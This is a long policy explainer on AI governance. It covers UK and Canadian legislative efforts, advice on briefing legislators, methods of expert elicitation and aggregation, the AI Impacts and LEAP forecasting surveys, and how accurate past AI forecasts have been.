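The amendment mentions superintelligence only once, in a list of dangers that ministers would have to report on every six months. The shutdown power would work just as well against a criminal who used an ordinary AI system to attack the electricity grid. This made the proposal useful to MPs who cared about cybersecurity and had no opinion on AGI. The amendment fits advanced AI into an existing area of policy, as legislators in Idaho and Colorado did with narrow AI.

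MPs considered the amendment in a Commons debate on 16 June. In September, peers also called for an emergency "kill switch" (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). Days later the government rejected the idea, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little good if the model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). That objection is strong for a model running abroad but weaker for one causing damage from a British data centre.

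On 19 October the government put forward an AI amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing more of them. In the commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the amendment would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. ControlAI's campaign and the AI incidents of 2026 may both have helped put the amendment on the agenda, but the public record isn't enough to separate their effects.

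In Canada, one ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and Andrea credits this work with a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk. Of the seven witnesses Andrea names, at least five came from ControlAI or other organisations that work on extreme risks from AI. Another, Connor Leahy, told the ethics committee that the first step should be "the prevention of the creation of superintelligence", according to openparliament.ca. The campaign thus persuaded legislators to hold hearings and then supplied some of the witnesses. This is ordinary lobbying, which companies also do, but members needed other witnesses to learn how much experts disagree.

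### How to brief a legislator

The practical advice from Zelizer's experiments has better support than García Martínez's, which reflects one adviser's experience of winning signatures.

- Begin with what the listener already knows. For many politicians that is a chatbot they have used to draft a speech. García Martínez found that terms such as "AGI" and "frontier systems" caused confusion, and advises explaining the idea in plain words instead.
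- Put the essentials on one page. Zelizer's format of current law, problem, proposed change and cost would suit an AI bill equally well.
- Mention a proposal's faults. Legislators responded to criticism of a bill as well as to praise, and an adviser who points out a flaw is easier to believe the next time.
- Suggest something the legislator can do. One politician interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A question to a minister or a request for a hearing is within a single member's power. An international treaty is not.
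- Say how certain each claim is, and admit when a question falls outside your expertise. García Martínez thinks politicians distrust confident visitors because they meet so many of them.
- Give every party the same message. García Martínez noticed less difference between parties than between people with different backgrounds, and members of both American parties responded equally to the ethical emails.
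- Follow up politely, and ask for introductions. Few offices have staff with time to study AI, so an unanswered email may only mean that it arrived on a busy day. Zelizer's results on shared offices also suggest that information can spread from one member to another.

Some techniques that help win support are bad for informing people. A politician given a list of famous people who fear extinction learns who is worried, but not how many other experts think the danger is exaggerated. Someone who wanted to inform the politician would present both groups and explain what they disagree about.

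### A trial of briefings on advanced AI

A proper trial would apply Zelizer's method to Schiff and Schiff's subject. The organisers would invite legislators to a briefing on AI and assign them to groups only after they had accepted. Every group would then consist of legislators interested enough to accept, which would remove the selection problem in ControlAI's figures. The results would apply only to legislators who accept such invitations, who are also the only ones anyone can brief.

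One group of legislators would get a 45-minute briefing on advanced AI, covering how capabilities have changed, what might come next and why experts disagree. A second would get 45 minutes from the same presenters on AI already in use, such as hiring software. The second group is needed because a friendly visit might change a legislator's answers whatever its subject. A third group would wait six months for its briefing. If a major AI incident occurred in the meantime, all three groups would hear about it, so its effect would not be mistaken for the briefing's.

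Specialists who expect AGI soon and specialists who doubt it should write the material together, and the presenters would have to stick to it. García Martínez recommends changing about a fifth of a pitch as one learns what works, which is sensible in a campaign but would spoil a trial. Legislators who share an office would go into the same group, since information spreads between them.

The organisers should measure understanding first. Before the briefing and again some months later, they could ask legislators to explain the difference between narrow and general-purpose AI, describe how people might lose control of a system, and give the best argument against worrying about it. They could also ask how likely particular developments are by particular dates. A legislator whose answers improved would count as a success even if they became less worried. ControlAI's method would miss that success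 because the legislator wouldn't sign.

Researchers would measure action by searching the public record for speeches, questions, cosponsored bills and votes, without knowing which group each legislator was in. This avoids relying on busy people to return a survey. The count should include work on present-day AI, such as facial recognition, to show whether a briefing on superintelligence takes time away from it. A flawed AI bill would be a particularly good test, as a flawed bill was for Zelizer. If a bill defined superintelligence so loosely that it banned products already on sale, well-informed legislators should notice.

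Such a trial would need about 500 legislators in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support for a single bill from 8.1% to 13.5%, the average effect of Zelizer's briefings. Zelizer needed only 76 legislators because each was tested on 16 separate bills. This would be difficult with AI, because a briefing on one AI bill would probably affect opinions of the next. About 175 people in each group would be enough to detect a moderate improvement on a knowledge test. The United States has more than 7,300 state legislators, so even the larger trial is possible, though 1,000 or more personal briefings would be expensive.

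The organisers would also have to take more care over consent than Zelizer did. Zelizer had the approval of the legislature's leaders but did not tell legislators that the study would use their cosponsorships as data. Zelizer also chose bills with broad support, partly to avoid influencing a contested policy. AI policy is contested, so participants should know that they are in a study and who is paying for it. Neither an AI company nor a campaign like ControlAI should run the trial, though both could help check the briefing material for mistakes.

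## How is expert judgement about future AI collected?

Nobody has data on when AGI will arrive or how often people will lose control of AI systems, so an official who wants a number has to rely on somebody's judgement. Asking one famous scientist is quick, but expert elicitation is more careful. An organiser asks several experts the same precise questions, usually requests probabilities, and follows rules meant to reduce common mistakes. Scientists used this method to advise on how dangerous the volcano was during the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

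M. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote one of the best-known guides to expert elicitation, warns that it is neither a cheap nor an easy alternative to research. In Morgan's view, it makes sense only when the best research still leaves too much unknown and the decision can't wait. Many decisions about advanced AI meet both conditions.

### Choosing the experts and the question

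The organiser first has to ask whether the subject has any experts. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan's 2014 guide, distinguishes subjects on which some people know enough to make an informed prediction from subjects on which nobody does. A virologist who has worked with a pathogen for twenty years can say how hard it is to grow, but it is less clear that anyone has comparable knowledge of AGI, which nobody has built. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends choosing people more for their knowledge of the subject than for their training in statistics, and asking them about things they might observe directly. For AI, this favours questions about next year's fraud losses over questions about superintelligence.

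The results depend on which experts are chosen and on the form they fill in. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* of two flame retardants, the experts complained about the procedure. They thought people had interpreted some questions differently. They also wanted an "I don't know" option separate from "very low confidence", because the form offered only the latter.

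A good forecasting question has an answer that everyone will later accept. "Will AI be dangerous by 2030?" fails this test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey in which experts estimated when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count because the question covered only initial releases, and Anthropic had already released both models. Without that distinction, people would still be arguing about whose forecast was right. An official therefore has to read the exact question before using the answer.

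Organisers ask experts for numbers because words are too vague. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The officer who chose the phrase later said he had meant odds of about three to one against.

### From a first estimate to a revised one

Most people, including experts, are too sure of their answers. An organiser can show them this by starting with practice questions that have known answers, such as the length of a river, and asking each person for a range they are 90% sure contains the true answer. Usually, far more than a tenth of the ranges miss it. Experts who have just seen their own ranges miss tend to give wider ones afterwards.

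The order of the questions also affects the answers. Someone who first names 2040 as the most likely date for AGI will often then choose early and late dates close to it. Organisers therefore ask for the extremes first and the best guess last.

The IDEA protocol, which researchers in Australia developed, combines these lessons. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

- Each expert studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a probability that the truth lies between the two extremes.
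- The group sees everyone's answers without names and discusses the reasons for the differences. Someone may have misread the question or know of a study the others have missed.
- Each expert then gives a second estimate in private.
- The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically.

The older Delphi method also uses repeated anonymous rounds, but it generally aims for consensus. *We're only in it for the knowledge?* describes it as one of the first formal methods of elicitation. In an early experiment at RAND, which developed the method, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000. After several rounds the estimates were much closer together, but nobody could check whether they had become more accurate. Researchers have since applied the method to AI,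 and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 such studies from 2014 to 2024.

Anonymity matters because people defer to senior colleagues and dislike changing their minds in public. Discussion can also make a group less certain, which would be an improvement if its experts were overconfident. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a study of New Zealand bays, reports this drop in certainty.

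This advice is sensible, but the health care guidelines found a lack of empirical evidence behind the recommendations for almost every choice of method.

### Combining the answers

Suppose three experts put the chance of some event by 2035 at 5%, 20% and 60%. An organiser who wants one number has at least three ways to get it.

- The mean is (5 + 20 + 60) ÷ 3 = 28.3%.
- The median, or middle answer, is 20%.
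- The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the three answers become 5/95 = 0.0526, 20/80 = 0.25 and 60/40 = 1.5. Multiplied together they make 0.0197, and the cube root of that is 0.270. Turned back into a probability, this is 0.270 ÷ 1.270 = 21.3%.

The rules differ most in how they treat an extreme answer. In the table below, one expert at a time changes their mind.

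| The three answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 20%, 60% | 28.3% | 20% | 21.3% |
| 5%, 20%, 90% | 38.3% | 20% | 32.9% |
| 0.1%, 20%, 60% | 26.7% | 20% | 6.7% |

The mean makes sense if the organiser thinks one of the experts has the right picture but has no idea which. With three experts, each equally likely to be right, the mean of their answers is the correct probability. The median makes sense if the organiser suspects that extreme answers come from carelessness or a misread question, because it doesn't depend on how extreme those answers are.

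The geometric mean of odds gives extra weight to answers close to 0% or 100%, as if they reflected strong evidence. In the last row, an expert who moves from 5% to 0.1% lowers the combined figure from 21.3% to 6.7%, while the arithmetic mean hardly changes. This drop is reasonable if the expert knows something that rules the event out, but not if the expert just likes to sound certain. A single answer of 0% would make the result 0% whatever everyone else answered.

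### Weighting experts by their record

All three rules count every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, called the classical model, that gives more weight to experts who have shown they can judge uncertainty. Scientists used it on Montserrat.

Besides the questions of interest, each expert answers a set of questions from their own field whose answers the organiser knows but the expert doesn't. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that they think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle value and a 95% chance that it is below the high value. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert would on average have one true answer below the low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high value. An overconfident expert might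 have five below the low value and five above the high value.

The organiser then calculates two scores. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do this badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, because a forecast that AI will do between 0% and 100% of office work can't be wrong but is no help. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration score falls below a cut-off. Calibration scores can differ between experts by a factor of thousands, whereas information scores rarely differ by more than a few times, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration.

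If the three experts in the example earned weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the combined figure would be 0.7 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 = 13.5%, about half the simple mean.

Cooke and a colleague tested the method on 33 professional studies. They used some of the known-answer questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to check the results. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 studies on a score that combined calibration and information. The higher scores came from narrower ranges, since the equally weighted answers were somewhat better calibrated.

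A recent contest between forecasting programs offers a loose parallel to pooling expert judgement. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below professional human forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below them. Adding weak forecasters to a group can therefore make its forecasts less accurate.

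Cooke's method is hard to apply to advanced AI because no question with a known answer closely resembles "when will AGI arrive?". An organiser could test experts on last year's progress in AI, but skill at judging the next twelve months may not extend to the next thirty years.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The surveys officials have probably heard most about skip most of these steps. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked large numbers of AI researchers for their forecasts, according to its *FAQ*. The experts did not discuss their answers with each other, and there was no second round.

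In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It randomly assigned them one of two descriptions of very advanced AI. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation.

| Wording | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
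|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2027 | 2047 |
| All occupations | 2037 | 2116 |

The two milestones ought to arrive at about the same time, because occupations are made up of tasks and machines that were better at every task should be able to do every job. Yet the dates given for a 50% chance of each were 69 years apart. The group's answers were therefore inconsistent, although no individual's were, because different people answered the two questions.

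One possible reason is that the people asked about occupations had to start by considering particular jobs, including one they expected machines to take over last. Thinking about a surgeon or a priest may make full automation seem further away than thinking about "tasks" does. Nobody knows which wording produced the better forecast.

In the 2022 survey, the dates were 2060 for all tasks and 2164 for all occupations. Over the next year, as ChatGPT became famous, the first date moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier. Both changes are smaller than the gap between the two wordings in 2023. The 2023 answers are now three years old, and AI has changed a lot since, so they are useful mainly as a warning against quoting a single date from a survey.

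### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to fix several of these problems with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the same people answer new questions about once a month. The panel began in June 2025, with some funding from Open Philanthropy, and should run for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting world events, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

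Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys. They can also win prizes for accuracy, under a scoring rule that gives them the best chance of winning if they report what they believe. Each survey has five or six questions with written rules for deciding the answer, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on it. For a quantity such as electricity use, experts give a middle estimate, a low value that they think the truth has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. They also write down their reasons.

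Asking the same people again shows whether they have changed their minds. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If the two surveys had questioned different people, changes that small could easily have come from who took part.

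Despite the good design, the institute initially misreported one result, announcing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events had most closely matched the rapid scenario. A predicted vote share is different from a probability, since someone can predict that a candidate will get 55% of the vote and still be 90% sure that the candidate will win. The institute corrected the wording after a reader pointed this out in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* criticizes the summary of a later survey for also losing the nuance of the full report. That survey was about when AI would outdo superforecasters, so Good Judgment, which maintains the list of them, has a commercial interest in how the survey was perceived.

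### What the panel expected in 2026

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. To count as AGI, a system on sale to the public had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. (A footnote to the institute's summary instead defines AGI as a system that outperforms the best human on the vast majority of such tasks.) The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050 and gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039.

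The date in the institute's heading, "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the 80% chance of that by 50% gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rather than the 50% most people would take the heading to mean. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039. These figures are rough, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the experts' overall estimates.

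The national security practitioners surveyed at about the same time gave a median of 2032. They answered a different question under a different definition, so the 18-year gap is weak evidence of which group is more optimistic about AI.

The panel's later surveys compared a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, with a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The figures below are median expert forecasts from the surveys of May–June and June–July 2026. The institute describes the second survey in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

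| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

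The same experts expected rapid progress both to prevent over a million deaths a year from three diseases and to make a global disaster several times more likely. An adviser who reported only the top half or only the bottom half of the table would mislead an official without stating anything false.

The institute summarises the difference in catastrophic risk as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. Slowing AI down would not necessarily cut the risk by these amounts. A world with rapid progress might differ in other ways, such as weaker regulation or fiercer competition between countries, and the experts' figures include the effects of those differences too.

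Respondents thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Experts most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

### From test scores to real-world risk

Government testers can measure whether a model answers virology questions correctly, but no test directly measures how much likelier that makes an epidemic, which is what a minister wants to know. Asking experts for estimates can help connect test results to that risk, but it requires specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute said in the comments on its launch post that it tends to study particular risks outside LEAP, its expert panel, so that it can recruit people who know those risks closely.

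In 2025, for example, it asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%. It then asked them to suppose that a language model could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, and the median rose to 1.5%. Most thought models would not reach that level until after 2030, but when researchers ran the test, a model from OpenAI had already reached it. The experts also estimated that safeguards, including compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

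This is much more useful to an official than a test score, because it links a result that a testing body can measure to a harm, and then to a step that a government could take. But the fivefold rise is still a judgement. Nobody observed any epidemics, and the experts had just been wrong about how soon models would pass the test.

A more detailed approach splits an attack into steps. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has tried this for cyberattacks, using experts' estimates of how much a model that can solve hacking exercises of a given difficulty would help an attacker. In an example with invented numbers, a criminal has to get into a hospital's network, avoid detection and then lock the files. Experts estimate that without AI these steps have a 30%, 40% and 50% chance of success, each assuming that the earlier steps worked, so the whole attack succeeds 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6% of the time. With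 a model's help, the chances rise to 50%, 50% and 60%, and the attack succeeds 15% of the time. Multiplying each overall success rate by the number of attempts and the average damage gives the expected loss with and without AI.

Splitting the problem into steps lets a specialist in detection estimate only detection, and it shows which defence would help most. But errors multiply across the steps. If each estimate in a three-step chain is 20% too high, the result is 73% too high. An attacker may also find a route that the model leaves out.

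The institute has since begun to use AI models as the experts. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which several leading language models estimate the probability of catastrophes in near real time. It reports that the best models now approach superforecasters in accuracy. Models cost far less than a panel of professors and can give new estimates the day after a major incident. However, they were trained on much of the same human writing, so agreement among five models is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts. Their track record also comes from questions that are resolved fairly soon, which are very different from questions about global catastrophe.

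### Can people who build AI predict it?

People who are skilled at building AI are not necessarily skilled at predicting its progress. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first AI Impacts survey, raises this objection to its own results and cites a long study in which political experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. The report also argues that, although individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been impressively regular over longer periods. AI researchers could use similar trends to make their forecasts, and combining many forecasts is usually more accurate than picking one at random.

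LEAP allows a more direct comparison because AI experts and people chosen purely for their forecasting record answer identical questions. The two groups mostly agreed, but where they differed in the first three surveys, the experts tended to expect more progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts had underestimated progress over the previous 18 months but still predicted it more accurately than superforecasters. So knowledge of the field seems to have improved forecasts, at least over a short period of very fast change.

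Murphy and colleagues plan to test whether the people who do best on short-term questions hold different views about 2050 or 2100. This applies Cooke's idea to AI and has the same weakness, since nobody has a track record on AGI.

### Who answers the survey?

People who respond to these surveys may be unusually convinced that AI matters, as in the survey of national security practitioners. About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. The institute built the LEAP panel from referrals and from lists of about 4,000 people. Of the people on those lists, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey, and about 3.5% of those on the industry lists did. Staff of the leading AI laboratories, who may know the most about future AI, made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered.

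Murphy and colleagues also checked whether the experts had links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Experts with such links made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who responded. The main results hardly changed when the team reweighted the answers to count over-represented groups less and under-represented groups more.

That is reassuring about effective altruists, but reweighting can correct only for traits the organiser recorded. If the economists who joined were more impressed by AI than those who ignored the invitation, adjusting for age, education or employer would not reveal it. Panels also lose members over time, and 23% fewer experts completed the second survey than the first.

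LEAP's sample is still much better documented than most of the expert opinion that reaches officials. When a minister consults a few scientists, for example, nobody calculates the response rate.

### Two camps behind one number

If half of a panel puts the chance of a disaster at 2% and the other half at 60%, the mean is 31%. A government that planned for 31% would be relying on an estimate that nobody on the panel believes.

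For each question with a range of answers, Murphy and colleagues separated the uncertainty within each expert's forecast from the disagreement between experts. Individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement for 51%. For example, a quarter of the experts expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in at least half of the sales revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected a tenth or less.

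Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups, so profession does not explain why individual experts disagree. An official therefore can't deal with the disagreement by inviting one person from each profession. It is more useful to know what the experts at each end of the range think will happen and why.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk of a global catastrophe because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to grow large enough to kill a tenth of the world's people. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into protective measures. This disagreement is about how governments behave, which experienced officials may understand better than the AI experts do.

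## How accurate have AI forecasts been, and how should an official read them?

Enough short-range forecasts about AI have come due to compare them with what happened. Most forecasters underestimated AI test scores and company revenue. Nobody can check a forecast of AGI by 2050 for years, and forecasts of catastrophe have no comparable record. Officials also need to read forecasts correctly, because even one with a good record is of little use if they misunderstand it.

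### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability, written as a decimal, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a new model passes a hacking test, a forecaster who gave this a 20% chance scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and one who gave it 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and someone who answers 50% every time averages 0.25.

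Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's average score under this rule. If a person correctly believes an event is 70% likely, saying 70% will give an average score of 0.21, while saying 100% will give a worse average of 0.30.

An official can take a forecaster's probabilities at face value if the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. About a fifth of the events given a 20% chance should happen, for example. But a well-calibrated forecaster can still be unhelpful. Suppose it rains on 26 days out of 100. One forecaster gives a 26% chance of rain every day. Another gives 90% on 20 days, 18 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 80, 8 of which are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.19 and the second 0.09, where lower is better.

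Forecasting scores are comparable only when the forecasts answer the same questions. Someone who says every year that there is a 1% chance of a devastating pandemic will score almost perfectly in most years without knowing anything about viruses. A score below 0.25 is therefore not always a sign of skill, although *Prediction Markets*, a guide by the trading firm Keyrock, treats it as one.

A score based on only a few questions can also mislead. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a provisional score of 0.086 for its own forecasters on 16 races, against 0.101 for the betting site Polymarket (lower is better). Nearly two-fifths of that lead came from one race, Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave 43%.

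Judging calibration takes many more forecasts than that. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million forecasts from four public platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the stated probabilities implied. Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew-language *Tel Aviv University Study*, adds that the probabilities were systematically too high for technology, military conflict and international relations, and too low for elections. AI policy draws heavily on the first three subjects, so the good overall average gives officials little assurance that the forecasts they use are well calibrated.

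### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduced the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics made forecasts and tried, mostly without success, to change one another's minds. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

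By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
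| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the 2.3% forecast has a Brier score of 0.95 and the 8.6% forecast has a score of 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, so both groups would have done far better by giving even odds.

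Events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. If the four outcomes had been unrelated, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But better language models raised all the scores together, so the forecasters' error was closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median did not clearly beat the trend rule either. The rules were hard to beat because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. An official who hears a forecast should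 ask what would happen if the current trend continued, and why the forecaster expects something different.

The experts may have forecast AI better than superforecasters partly because they were optimistic about their own field and AI progress sped up. Climate experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters, but progress in their field did not speed up, so their optimism made their forecasts less accurate. The median climate expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The climate experts were also less accurate than superforecasters on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity.

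### Revenue and mathematics in 2025 and 2026

The more recent record is similar. In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including some made for the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
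| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to reach 60% or more on the programming test's hardest problems by 2030.

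The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that even in the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave only a 5% chance of it happening that year.

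Alexander also reports that specialised AI forecasting programs now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as those about elections, but that they too have underestimated AI progress. An official therefore can't avoid this underestimation by replacing the human panel with a program.

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts of AI progress were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would fall partway back to the older, slower trend, but it didn't. He also misread test scores. When capability grows by a steady percentage, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A minister shown a score of 4% could easily conclude that AI was far from passing the test, even though a few more doublings would get it most of the way.

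Todd isn't a neutral judge. In a March 2025 article, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and the review makes that article look cautious. But a panel had set many of the questions in advance, and the review includes Todd's own wrong forecasts as well as other people's.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

Predictions of AI have often been much too early. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon thought machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) keeps a list of prominent recent predictions, and by September 2026 five of its eleven had come due. Four of the five had failed:

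- Geoffrey Hinton's, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Dario Amodei's, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

The one success was a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, the result that superforecasters had thought almost impossible.

Todd found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. An official who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well. This finding conflicts with the list less than it seems to, because the list counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss and picks out the loudest claims, which are unlikely to be the most careful. A year's delay matters much more to a ministry planning next year's hiring than to a legislature writing a law meant to last ten years.

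Hinton expected AI to become good at reading scans and wrongly concluded that hospitals would stop needing radiologists. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to This Job*, reports that Hinton has admitted the mistake. Bolt, who writes for a conservative site, uses the case to argue against AI "doomerism", but a wrong forecast about hospital jobs has little bearing on whether people can control a superintelligence. The case is still a good warning against assuming that a job will disappear because AI becomes good at one of its tasks.

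Revenue can mislead in the same way. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, projected that the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Yet the scenario team estimated that events overall had moved only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

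### What the record can't tell

Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on total economic output or employment by late 2026, even though they badly underestimated its ability in mathematics. This should discourage officials from treating a correct forecast of test scores as proof that the forecaster understands society.

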